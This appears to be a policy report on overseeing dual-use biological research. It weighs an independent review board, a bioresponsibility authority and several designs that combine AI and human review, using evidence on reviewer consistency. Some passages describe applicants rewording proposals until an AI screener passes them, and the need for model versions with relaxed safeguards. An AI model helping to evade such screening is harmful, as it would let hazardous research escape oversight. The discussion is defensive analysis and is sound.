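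Developers train their models to refuse dangerous biology questions, which could keep an AI reviewer from covering every proposal. SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions in a test on human pathogens, while Anthropic's older Opus 4 refused more than 90%. A government would need versions with relaxed safeguards, which companies have reason to guard closely.

A simpler argument is speed. An AI reviewer could answer the same day, while the ITPRB's stage alone may take 90 days. Before applying, the microbiologist could run two versions of her last experiment past the AI and choose the safer one. She could also keep rewording the riskier one until it passed, so somebody would have to log every attempt. A fast verdict also wouldn't shorten the weeks she and her IRE need to write the mitigation plan.

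The strongest of the three arguments may be that an AI reviewer can be tested. Before relying on one, and again after every update, an agency could give it the same proposal a thousand times, changing one detail each time. An IBC can't be tested this way because its members would remember the proposal. The agency could also collect experiments whose results appeared after the model's training ended, show the model only the plans, and ask it to predict the results. This would supply some known outcomes like those Meehl's formulas had. They would at least cover whether a microbe changes, if not whether anyone would fall ill.

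Testers would struggle to find enough dangerous proposals. To be 95% confident that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of hazards, they need about 300 hazardous proposals and no misses. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes 46 tasks with a concealed hazard, written by a team of 14 experts. A reviewer with a perfect score on those tasks could still miss about 6% of hazards, and the models tested missed far more than that. Missed hazards are the errors that matter most, but an agency could measure false alarms much more precisely because harmless proposals are plentiful.

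### Where AI already drafts or decides cases

Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside court, has offered an AI arbitrator for construction cases that can be decided from documents alone, if both sides agree to use it. The system sorts the claims and evidence, asks the parties to confirm that its interpretation is correct, and drafts a decision with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it. Legally, a person still decides, although this is the example people are most likely to cite for AI decision-making. It also differs from biosafety review because the parties choose the process and mostly risk their own money, while people living near a laboratory could be harmed by research without having had any say in how it was reviewed.

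Germany's administrative procedure law has allowed fully automated official decisions since 2017, provided that another law permits them and they leave no room for discretion. Tax offices issue some assessments this way, and a taxpayer can bring in an official by explaining unusual circumstances on the form. Dual-use review would not currently qualify because so much of it relies on discretion. Review of routine classes of work might qualify if a government wrote precise enough thresholds.

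Canada's immigration department lets software confirm that straightforward visitor-visa applicants are eligible, but only an officer can refuse someone. This protects applicants, who would suffer from a wrong refusal. In biosafety, a wrong approval is the worse mistake, and letting applicants appeal won't correct it, because a researcher won't challenge permission to do her own experiment. Her neighbours won't know she has it. If AI systems made the decisions, other people, such as the biosafety officer and the committee's unaffiliated members, would therefore need the right to appeal, and the appeals panel would need to re-examine a random share of unchallenged approvals.

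## The case for combining AI advice with human decisions, and for a stronger human board

People can think that dangerous research is reviewed badly now and still not want an AI system to take over the job. Some would move the decision to an independent body of people, because the university wants the grant and the agency that checks the proposal may already be keen to fund it. Others would leave the decision with human committees and give them an AI reviewer to catch what they miss. A country could do both, although people mostly argue for them separately.

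### A board that could refuse funding

The idea of an independent body has advanced furthest in the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board separate from NIH and every other research funder. The board's decisions would bind the funding agency, whereas the ITPRB, which can include government officials, only makes recommendations to it.

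The President would appoint the board's nine members: an executive director who is a distinguished life scientist, five other life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. The Senate would have to confirm the director. Nobody who had worked for the federal government in the previous three years could join. No more than four members at a time could have past or present ties to certain bodies, including the defence department and NIH's infectious-disease institute. The President could remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and would have to explain the removal to Congress within ten days.

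An applicant would state, under penalty of perjury, whether the work was high-risk, meaning either DURC on a "high-consequence pathogen" or work that may make such a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. The funding agency would check the statement and send high-risk proposals to the board. Within 120 days, the board would decide by majority vote whether the agency could fund the work, and would set minimum safety and security measures. The bill lists eleven things for members to consider, such as whether a less risky procedure could bring the same benefits, but makes none of them decisive, so the value judgement would be left to the board's nine named members.

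The board could also look beyond what applicants declared. Agencies would have to notify it of every planned life-science award at least 30 days ahead, and it could hold up any of them for a full review. Whether the board reviews the cattle microbiologist's proposal might depend on that power. A pathogen counts as high-consequence if it is on a list or would probably spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill, and her bacterium may meet neither condition. The 2026 policy sends her plan to the ITPRB, but under the bill it might reach the board only if someone picked it out of thousands of notices. The bill caps the staff at 25 and allows $30 million a year.

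Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in March 2025. The Senate's homeland security committee approved it 11–2 that July, with two Democrats against, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The committee had passed an earlier version 8–1 in 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). The official record at govinfo, last updated in January 2026, lists no action after 17 September 2025, when the bill went onto the Senate's calendar, and a search of later news found none. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

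### Delay and overreach

Microbiologists raised their main objections to the 2024 version. In a letter to Paul and Peters, ASM (2024) accepted that review needed improving but called the bill's definitions unclear and inconsistent with other federal ones. The society feared that "whole new swaths of research" would face unnecessary regulation. It wanted decisions within a reasonable time, such as 30 to 60 days, and several biosafety and biosecurity professionals with practical experience on the board. It also pointed out that the bill offered no money for high-containment laboratories or staff training, though such funding might do more for safety.

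The 2025 text meets few of these requests. It allows 120 days, reserves one seat for a biosafety expert and still funds only the board. Its definition of DURC is now very close to the one in the May 2024 White House policy, which ASM had recommended as a starting point. But the 2026 policy has since replaced the 2024 policy, so passing the bill as written would again leave researchers with two sets of definitions.

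The suspensions of 2025 make the worry about overreach more credible. ASM (2025), writing on behalf of 40 organisations, told NIH's director that the loss of dozens of grants was holding back treatments and diagnostics. According to Huxiu, some of the paused projects were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. But those suspensions came from an executive order, with agencies applying broad definitions in a hurry. They don't show how a board of scientists would vote on individual proposals, and researchers whose work was stopped might prefer that kind of review.

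The sponsors' case is mostly about trust, and they don't seem to have answered ASM point by point. In *Dr. Rand Paul’s Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (Office of Senator Rand Paul, 2025), Paul said the bill would keep financial motives out of public health decisions. Morgan Griffith, who introduced the House version, said NIH had proved incapable of reviewing risky applications properly. Peters argued that independent oversight would help keep research "effective, innovative, and safe", in effect denying that safety and progress conflict.

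The bill contains a better reply to the concern about delay, at least for emergencies. If an agency asks for an urgent review and the board hasn't decided within 15 days, the agency may start funding the work temporarily. For ordinary proposals, an agency can't fund high-risk work without the board's approval, and the bill sets no consequence if the board misses its 120-day limit. A slow or understaffed board could therefore block research without voting against it.

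### An authority that covers private laboratories

The Senate bill would not cover most privately funded research. In *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*, a paper from Texas A&M University, Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) want rules that apply regardless of who funds the research. "Bioresponsibility" is their word for doing life-science research ethically, securely and safely. They count at least eight federal programmes, across four agencies and two departments, that share responsibility for it, and nobody is clearly in charge. They propose a single agency that would report to the President and would not fund or promote research, like the US agencies that oversee nuclear power and air travel.

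Snyder and colleagues wrote before the 2026 policy and used the 2024 policy's categories. Under their proposal, a panel inside the authority would review all work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The researcher's institution would review other dual-use research, or could ask the authority to do so. The authority would receive the institution's results and could comment on them, but could overrule the institution only in extreme circumstances. This leaves more room for local knowledge than the Senate bill does.

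The proposal is also gentler with researchers than the Senate bill. Anyone under the authority's rules could appeal to a review board that includes outside experts, whereas the bill only lets the head of the funding agency ask for a meeting. The authority would treat most breaches as chances to learn, but would move straight to penalties for recklessness or intentional wrongdoing. A separate office would answer questions and give legal protection to people who followed its advice. The microbiologist might well ask such an office about her last experiment before writing it up, but she has less reason to raise a doubt with an agency that can bar her from federal grants for five years.

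The paper offers little evidence that a new authority would work. It cites Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which have more unified oversight and very productive biologists. That suggests that firm rules needn't ruin research, but it doesn't show that they catch more hazards. The paper also acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether many existing safety requirements do any good, and a new authority would start with the same lack of evidence.

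An independent board would remove one cause of bad decisions, the reviewer's stake in the grant. Its members could still overlook a dangerous step or judge the same plan differently at different times, and they would still depend heavily on what applicants chose to declare. Adding an AI reviewer is meant to help with these problems, and there are at least four ways to do it.

### Sorting proposals by urgency

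In the most modest design, people still read every proposal, and the AI changes only the order. It reads each proposal on the day it arrives, marks any passage that might lead to one of the seven DGOF outcomes, and assigns a priority. The committee's coordinator puts the worrying proposals at the top of the next agenda and finds a specialist to read them. The rest wait their turn, or go to a single member if the rules allow it.

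Ranking proposals with software can help an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) focus on those that most need its attention. When the whole committee reviews everything, a request to use a familiar cell line takes time away from reviewing an experiment that could change which hosts a microbe infects. But members may skim the proposals the software ranks low. A committee could guard against this by placing a few randomly chosen low-ranked proposals, unlabelled, among the high-ranked ones and counting how often members find something serious in them.

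The nearest American example is ARPA-H's IGoR pilot, where experts work with AI summaries of the initial submissions. ARPA-H is looking for research worth funding, so a poor summary might make it miss a good idea. In a biosafety review, a summary that left out the last part of the microbiologist's plan would hide the only part that needed review. A committee that copied the pilot should probably have the software point to passages in the proposal instead of summarising it. ARPA-H could also make its pilot much more useful to others by giving some experts the submissions without summaries and publishing how far the two groups' ratings differed.

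### A blind second reading

Here the AI reviewer acts as a second reader. The members of the microbiologist's IRE read her plan, and each records a rating before seeing any AI output, which is the order Hosseini and colleagues recommend. The AI reviewer rates the same documents without seeing the members' ratings. An administrator then compares the ratings. If they roughly agree, the review continues as usual. If they differ by more than a margin set in advance, the file goes to a few experts from other institutions, who read it afresh before looking at both sets of reasons.

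Combining AI advice with human decisions addresses a committee's blind spots, such as when a panel of bacteriologists misses a problem that any virologist would notice. It could also expose some inconsistency in the committee's decisions, since the AI's advice is more likely to differ from an unusually lenient or harsh decision.

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 proposals, 5 of them dangerous, suppose the committee and the AI reviewer each catch 4 of the 5 and each wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about roughly 96 proposals, which the outside experts would then have to review. On average, the committee alone would miss one dangerous proposal, and four times in five the AI reviewer would flag it and send it to the experts. About 47 of the disagreements would be over harmless proposals that the committee had wrongly flagged, so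 those applicants would get another hearing. A similar number would be over harmless proposals that the committee had rightly passed, which would now be delayed.

Ninety-six extra reviews to find one hazard seem worthwhile if the hazard is a possible pandemic, but not if it is a minor laboratory infection. A university could halve the work by calling in the experts only when the AI reviewer objects to something the committee has passed, but applicants the committee wrongly flagged would then lose their second hearing. The calculation also depends on the committee and the AI making different mistakes. If they tend to overlook the same things, they will agree on the proposals that matter most, and the second reading will add very little.

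### Finding similar past decisions

In a third design, the AI system helps the committee consult past decisions. Staff store each proposal with the decision, the conditions and the reasons. When the microbiologist applies, the system searches for the most similar cases and shows members the original documents. They might learn that another committee had approved a similar change in a weakened strain but refused it in an ordinary one. They can still decide differently, but they have to write down why.

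This is meant to address unequal treatment of similar cases and the loss of knowledge when a long-serving committee member retires. For the first problem, the U.S. government policy allows the White House science office and other agencies to periodically review a subset of studies to see whether funders apply the rules consistently. But that review comes after the decisions, when a laboratory may already have lost a year's work.

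Such a system doesn't yet have many past decisions to search. The standard minutes in NIH's draft policy would help with routine biosafety cases, but the ITPRB will begin with no decisions of its own. A search can also return a case that looks similar because it involves the same microbe, even though the planned change is quite different. And if the first committee was wrong, its mistake becomes a precedent for later committees.

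Mann and colleagues (2025) made a more ambitious proposal for IRBs in *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review*. They would further train a language model on research-ethics literature and institutions' own records, then connect it to a system for looking up current rules and relevant cases. The model would screen applications before the meeting, prepare a preliminary analysis and check decisions for consistency, while people would still make the critical judgements. They called for pilot studies, as the proposal itself does not show that the approach works.

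Training on a committee's records would be harder to justify in dual-use review. An IRE probably has few dangerous proposals in its files, and the extra training could teach the model the committee's bad habits along with its good ones. With plain retrieval, members can see which old decision they are about to copy and can disagree with it.

### Reading every negative attestation

The last design addresses the weakest point in the 2026 rules, their reliance on researchers to report their own hazards. An AI reviewer would read the full proposal behind each negative attestation, compare it with the seven outcomes, and quote any passage that seems to contradict the attestation. A human auditor would read the flagged proposals and question the researcher where necessary. Auditors would also read a random sample of unflagged proposals to find out what the AI reviewer was missing and whether applicants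 had learned to word their proposals to avoid being flagged.

Suppose 20 of 10,000 negative attestations in a year are wrong, which is again an invented figure. If the ITPRB audits the full 25% at random, its staff will read 2,500 proposals and can expect to find 5 of the 20. An AI reviewer that caught 80% of the wrong ones and falsely flagged 5% of the others would send people about 515 proposals, including 16 of the 20. Even a much worse AI reviewer would be useful, because it would only have to catch more than a quarter of the wrong attestations to do better than the largest random audit, with far less human reading.

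The ITPRB might not be allowed to select suspicious attestations for audit, because the policy lets it "randomly review and audit" them. Funding agencies have more freedom, because the policy doesn't prescribe how they do their own check for unreported hazards. An agency could probably use an AI reviewer for that check without waiting for a rule change, provided it kept the proposals secure.

The board in the Senate bill could use one in a similar way. It would receive notice of every federal life-science award and have about 30 days to decide whether to step in, and 25 people could not read all those proposals carefully.

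## Whether AI reviewers would be more consistent than people

Supporters of AI reviewers hope that an applicant's result will depend less on which committee reads the proposal. There is fairly good evidence that people disagree about dual-use risk, at least in borderline cases. The evidence on AI models' consistency is more limited, and much of it comes from other kinds of judgement.

### Steady but wrong

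Suppose the last part of the microbiologist's plan has a 10% chance of changing which hosts the bacterium infects, and proposals with a chance above 5% should go to national review. One reviewer, asked on five different days, estimates 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. The average is correct, but on one day in five the reviewer would not send the proposal to national review. A second reviewer estimates 2% every time, and so is perfectly consistent but never sends it.

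A reviewer can be noisy, giving different answers to the same question, or biased, erring consistently in one direction. Anyone can measure noise by asking the same question again, but measuring bias requires knowing the right answer. Consistency is therefore much easier to study than accuracy. A good consistency score is also easy to over-interpret, since a reviewer who approved every proposal would be perfectly consistent.

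*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) divides noise into three types, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Level noise arises because some reviewers are stricter than others about everything. Pattern noise comes from individual quirks, as when a committee member is relaxed about bacteria but nervous about viruses. Occasion noise arises when one person judges the same file differently on different days.

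If every university used one AI system with the same instructions, level noise and pattern noise between universities would disappear because there would be only one reviewer. The system's own strictness and quirks would remain as biases that every applicant faced. The only noise left would be occasion noise, which an agency could measure by having the system review the same proposal many times.

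### What experts made of four student projects

The most direct test of how consistently people judge dual-use risk is *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025), in which 18 experts and 49 students assessed four real projects from iGEM, an international competition where student teams engineer living things. One team worked on using insects to carry a protective virus to crops, and another expanded the set of building blocks that cells can use to make proteins. A third tried to make a fungus better at killing cockroaches, and the fourth engineered bacteria to produce psilocybin, a psychedelic drug that researchers are studying as a treatment for mental illness.

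The experts had reviewed earlier iGEM projects or assessed DURC, and the students had recently taken part in the competition. In 2021, each participant read a four-to-eight-page description of each project they chose to assess. They worked through questions adapted from the U.S. government's guide for institutions, then rated the overall risk from 1 to 5. They also considered eight ways of managing the risk, from extra training to stopping the project. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project.

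On two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology that could be DURC also varied, from 3% to 100%.

Two experts picked at random agreed on only about 60% of the eight risk measures. The experts recommended 2.4 measures on average, and two people who each chose that many at random would agree on about 58% of the eight. This calculation is rough because some measures were much more popular than others, but it suggests that most of the agreement could have come from how few measures the experts recommended. Agreement was higher, at 81%, on the two most disruptive measures, modifying and stopping a project, mainly because few experts recommended either.

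Greene and colleagues expected experts to vary less than students because they shared more knowledge, but found no evidence that they did. On average, experts rated the projects about 0.6 points less risky than students did and recommended fewer measures. With only 18 experts, the study could have missed a modest difference in spread, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as people might hope for from a panel of specialists.

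The cockroach fungus project shows why agreement among reviewers isn't enough. It had the lowest average risk rating of the four projects, and none of the experts who assessed it wanted to stop it. But iGEM considers it a near miss, and thought it serious enough to add new policies on gain-of-function projects. The team had built in a genetic switch to limit the fungus's spread, but had not addressed the possibility that someone could use its methods to enhance other pathogens. iGEM's view doesn't prove that the experts were wrong, since a project can be poorly handled without being very dangerous.

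The study probably overstates how much reviewers disagree about ordinary proposals, because nearly all of its cases were borderline. A separate group of experts had picked projects that raised some concern, and iGEM's rules exclude the most dangerous work. Reviewers also couldn't question the students who had done the work, as a committee could, and several complained that they had too little information. But committees exist largely for borderline cases, and removing the old list of 15 agents has given American reviewers more of them.

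### From individuals to panels

The participants in the iGEM study worked alone, whereas an IRE has at least five members. Greene and colleagues estimated what their results would mean for a panel of that size. Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project thought the team should stop or seriously consider stopping, as did one of the eight who assessed the psilocybin project.

If the same proportions hold among experts generally, two in eight would want to stop the insect project and one in eight would want to stop the psilocybin project. The chance that a panel of five contains nobody who wants to stop the project is then (1 − 2/8)^5, or 23.7%, for the insect project and (1 − 1/8)^5, or 51.3%, for the psilocybin project. Members who start out agreeing tend to grow more confident as they talk, so such a panel is unlikely to discover the case for stopping the project by itself.

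The calculation is sound, but eight people are a small sample. A result like two in eight would be unsurprising whether 10% or 40% of experts wanted to stop the insect project. If 10% did, 59% of panels would have no dissenter, compared with 8% of panels if 40% did.

Consistency also depends on how the panel handles dissent. Suppose members vote without changing each other's minds, and the majority wins. With a quarter of experts in favour of stopping the insect project, about 10% of panels would have the three votes needed. Two universities with the same proposal would then reach opposite verdicts a little less than one time in five. For the psilocybin project, fewer than 2% of panels would vote to stop. Majority voting therefore makes verdicts much more uniform than the members' individual opinions, but it does this by outvoting the minority, so a panel can miss a real problem that only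 the minority noticed.

Real panels talk before they vote, and there is some evidence about how this affects their scores. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers, divided them among four panels, and had the panels review overlapping sets from the same 25 cancer research applications. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the scores matched, as does the main study of AI models.

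Alpha compares the disagreement observed among reviewers (D_o) with the disagreement expected if all their scores were shuffled and reassigned at random (D_e). The formula is α = 1 − D_o/D_e. Perfect agreement gives 1, random scoring gives about 0, and a negative value means that reviewers agree less than they would by chance. When scores are on a scale, a three-point gap counts as more disagreement than a one-point gap. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 is high enough for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones.

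The correction for chance matters a great deal when hazards are rare. If two reviewers each flag 5 proposals out of 100, and only 2 of those are the same, they disagree about 6 proposals and agree about 94. That looks excellent, but most of the agreement is about harmless proposals, and both reviewers flagged only 2 of the 8 that at least one of them flagged. Because almost every rating is a pass, two ratings drawn at random from their combined pile would differ only about 9.5% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 6/9.5, or about 0.37.

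Before the meetings, agreement among the individual NIH reviewers, measured by alpha, was 0.08. Discussion raised agreement within each panel to 0.67 on average, but the panels settled on different views, and agreement between them fell from 0.23 to −0.05. In one panel, three reviewers were about to give an application a 4, on a scale where 1 is best. The chair remarked that the concerns were serious for such a good score, and all three changed it to a 5. Another panel gave the same application a 3, and a third ranked it too low to discuss.

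This weakens the case for expecting groups to vary less than individuals, as Greene and colleagues did. Groups may still vary less if members write down their own ratings before anyone speaks. There were also only four panels, and the comparison between them rests on 12 applications. The reviewers were judging scientific merit, on which people may differ more than they do about danger.

### Differences between institutions, and between grant reviewers

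A proposal's fate also depends on whether anyone looks for a dual-use problem. In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024) surveyed 520 people at American institutions, most of them biosafety professionals. About 52% of respondents at academic institutions said their workplace reviewed experiments for dual-use risk even when the 2014 policy didn't require it, compared with 28% at commercial ones. The figure was 20% where one person did all the biosafety and biosecurity work, and 56% where five or more people did it.

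These answers describe what gets reviewed, not whether two institutions would give the same proposal the same verdict. Some of the gap may be reasonable, since a company that works only with harmless cells has little to review. The difference by team size is harder to excuse, because a risky experiment is just as risky at a college with a single overworked biosafety officer. An AI reviewer might help most in such places, because it could read everything without the college hiring four more people.

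The best-known evidence on disagreement among scientific reviewers comes from grant review. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) examined 43 reviewers' ratings and written critiques of 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. An application's result appeared to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. This study seems to use the same panels as the 2017 study, so the two shouldn't count as independent findings.

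In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier explained that each reviewer was internally very consistent, but reviewers disagreed because they differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Similarly, two IREs that agreed on every fact about the cattle bacterium could easily classify the project differently because they interpreted the 2026 policy's "non-trivial likelihood" differently.

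The finding of no agreement at all is misleading, however. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee point out in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* that all 25 applications were good enough to win funding eventually. Measures like alpha estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between applications. If the applications are about equally good, those differences will be small compared with ordinary disagreements between reviewers. In another set of 72 grant applications, agreement among reviewers was often close to zero when only the best few were compared, but 0.37 across the whole range. Averaging three reviewers' scores would raise the 0.37 to about 0.64.

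The same caution applies to the iGEM study, whose four projects were all borderline. The experts would probably have looked much more consistent if the study had included a few obviously safe and obviously dangerous proposals, though the choice of projects can't explain away ratings that span four points out of five.

In a far larger study, Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian research funders and found middling average reliability of 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.75 would usually count as good. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, such as some people being habitual outliers. Most of it was specific to the application or unexplained. If dual-use review is similar, finding and retraining the harshest committee members would achieve very little.

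### How consistent the models are

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a large test of AI consistency on dual-use research. The researchers started with about 52,700 papers from bioRxiv, a website where biologists post their work before journals review it. A keyword search for dangerous agents and related terms left 2,361 papers, and they gave the 1,000 most recent to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model read only each paper's title and abstract, then scored the paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work might change which hosts a microbe can infect. It scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers flagged any paper whose average reached 3 on at least one criterion.

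The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers (23.2%). This rate can't be generalized to biology as a whole, because a keyword search had already selected the papers most likely to raise concern. The false alarm rate is unknown because human experts didn't check the flags on a large scale. A flagged paper could be anything from a real problem to a vaccine study whose abstract mentioned a frightening virus.

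Between the three runs, alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, depending on the criterion. About half of the criteria reached the 0.67 needed for tentative conclusions. The model was fairly consistent about whether a paper involved a pathogen that could spread widely among people, with an alpha of 0.78. It was much less consistent about whether an abstract revealed how to obtain a dangerous agent, where alpha was 0.33. Sharma and colleagues had devised that criterion, and they attribute the low figure partly to its unclear definition. So vague criteria seem to make both models and people less consistent.

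A second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, gave the same papers much lower scores on average: 0.19 across all the criteria, compared with 1.16 for GPT-4.1. If one university used GPT-4.1 and another used GPT-OSS 120B, with the same threshold, an applicant's chance of being flagged would probably depend heavily on which model their university used. The universities could easily fix this by each setting a threshold to suit its own model, but only if the two models rank papers in much the same order.

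GPT-4.1's 0.33 to 0.80 and the NIH reviewers' 0.08 don't show that AI is far more consistent than people, because the first range compares one model with itself and the second figure compares different people with one another. A fair comparison would need the same expert to rate the same abstract three times without remembering the earlier ratings. None of the studies of people described here tried that, though Pier's comment that reviewers are internally consistent suggests they might do quite well.

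An applicant cares how much her result depends on luck. At present it depends on which people happen to review her. If a national agency ran one model for everyone, only the variation between runs would affect her. Comparing runs of one model with reviews by different people is lopsided, but it is roughly the right comparison for that arrangement. It would be the wrong one if each university chose its own model, or if the supplier replaced the model every few months.

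*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) provides a more complete comparison. Four models judged whether flaws in 200 medical trials might have distorted the results. As in dual-use review, the reviewer reads a technical document, works through a checklist and gives a graded verdict. Half the trials had published human verdicts based on an older checklist, and half had verdicts based on a newer one. The study measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

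When the researchers repeated the assessments in a new session, the models' agreement with their own earlier ratings was between 0.47 and 0.71 on the older checklist and between 0.34 and 0.52 on the newer one. Their agreement with the human verdicts was lower, at 0.27 to 0.39 on the older checklist and 0.06 to 0.13 on the newer one. The models were moderately consistent but often disagreed with people, mostly because they flagged more concerns. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was one of the two most self-consistent models on the newer checklist, yet it gave the worst rating to only 5% of the trials that the human reviewers had rated worst.

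The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. According to Nyrhi and colleagues, trained people typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with one another on the newer checklist. A model can't agree closely with verdicts that vary this much, and on this evidence the models agreed with people not much worse than people agreed with each other.

### Newer models

GPT-4.1 and the models in the trial study date from 2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed. Studies of newer models have broadly similar findings, though none is about dual-use research. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro checked medical papers against a reporting checklist. They agreed completely with human reviewers on standard formatting items, but less on complex questions of method.

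*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how experts and AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered questions about cancer research papers. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did, but only on questions that called for long answers. The models wrote much more and listed more points, so their answers had more chances to overlap. The models agreed about as much as the experts did on multiple-choice questions and rating scales, which are closer to a reviewer's verdict.

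Several AI models can share a bias. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of computer security risk, found that five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated risks 1.66 points lower than human experts on average. The experts may have been too worried. But if dual-use reviewers are roughly right and models underrate biological risk in the same way, a very consistent AI reviewer would regularly approve research that is too dangerous. Only a test with known hazards could show whether this is the case.

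Some of the apparent noise in a model's judgments is easy to remove. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that even the most consistent of three models gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time on one common test of how well models judge answers. An agency could run the model 25 times and average the scores, which would cut the random part of the error to a fifth. Doing the same with people is expensive. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate from earlier grant studies that a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach good reliability.

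Averaging doesn't reduce bias or protect against changes in wording. Engineers can also set many models to give nearly the same answer to identical text, which would produce a high alpha without improving any decision. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a model's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people. A more demanding test would change details that shouldn't affect the rating. An agency could reorder the sections of the microbiologist's proposal, have someone rewrite it in plainer English, or swap her university for a less famous one, and see whether the rating changes. The reordered criteria in the bioRxiv study were a mild version of this test.

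A single well-tested system, with written thresholds and repeated runs, would very likely give more consistent verdicts than hundreds of separate committees. This would remove much of the luck that applicants now face, but the consistency would be much less valuable if the system were consistently wrong.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some disagreement is useful. If four bacteriologists see no problem with the cattle proposal and a virologist does, averaging their ratings would hide the most valuable opinion. Hesselberg and colleagues argue more generally that very high agreement can mean reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss. They add that there is a limit. A thermometer that varies by 0.3 °C from one moment to the next is still usable, but one that varies by 3 °C isn't, however good the reason.

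One way to tell useful disagreement from noise is to ask whether anyone can give a reason for it that others could check. The virologist can point to a passage and explain what worries her, but someone who would have rated the same proposal lower after lunch can't justify the difference. Disagreement within a committee is also more useful than disagreement between committees, because the members can learn from each other. When two committees in different states disagree, usually nobody finds out, and the only effect is that one applicant goes ahead and another doesn't.

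Differences in values are harder to classify. One expert may want to stop the insect project because she thinks society should accept almost no risk to its crops, while another would accept a small risk to save a harvest. Neither is mistaken, and a committee with both will have a better discussion. But Greene and colleagues argue that the people exposed to a risk should determine how much is acceptable, and an escaped microbe could harm people far from the university that approved the work. If universities apply different standards, they can't all be applying the public's. On this view, disagreement about values belongs in the debate over where to set the threshold, and once a public body has set it, variation in how committees apply it is mostly noise.

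That debate may be difficult. The American nuclear regulator sets a cautious limit that it assumes almost everyone would accept, but reactor accidents are much easier to model than the misuse of a published finding. Still, some of the disagreement in the iGEM study seems fixable without AI. Students rated the psilocybin project 3.5 on average and experts 1.8, perhaps because they disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. One sentence in the instructions could settle that. Participants also recommended extra security for that project more than 80% of the time, so a rule could require it by default and committees wouldn't have to debate it.

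Better forms may not be enough, though. The students rated each project once after reading about it and again after working through the government's questions, and their average ratings barely changed. Greene and colleagues also want reviewers to specify the harm they foresee and how it would happen, so that others can see where they disagree.

An AI reviewer could preserve some useful disagreement if its users wanted it to. Suppose an agency runs the cattle proposal 20 times, and the model recommends national review in 13 runs and a pass in 7. Reporting this split, instead of only a decisive-looking majority verdict, would show the agency that the case is close. The reasons given in the two sets of runs might also show which assumption the decision depends on. A person could then investigate that assumption, perhaps by asking the microbiologist about the strain she plans to use.

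## What went wrong in past decisions on dangerous experiments

Decisions can go wrong through honest disagreement, but also because reviewers all misjudge a proposal, favour someone's interests over the public's, or never see the proposal. A more perceptive reviewer, human or AI, would help with misjudgement. It would help with favouritism only if it didn't answer to people with a stake in the decision, and it could do nothing about an experiment that nobody submitted.

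The best-known American disputes contain some of each. Their outcomes don't show which decisions were mistakes, because GAO found no outbreak identified as definitively caused by research of this kind in the literature it reviewed for its January 2026 report. The main evidence is how people made the decisions.

### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. NIH had helped fund the work. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The government asked its biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, what the journals should publish.

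NSABB advised publishing the main finding of the H5N1 papers without the details. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members thought health officials needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, which had been uncertain until then. But the members feared that the full papers would let somebody else make the virus.

By then the experiments were finished. NSABB said that reviewers should deal with such problems early in the research, and that there were no specific guidelines for weighing the risks and benefits of future flu studies like these. The government released its policy on dual-use research on 29 March 2012, according to a National Academies timeline. NSABB met that same day to review the papers again.

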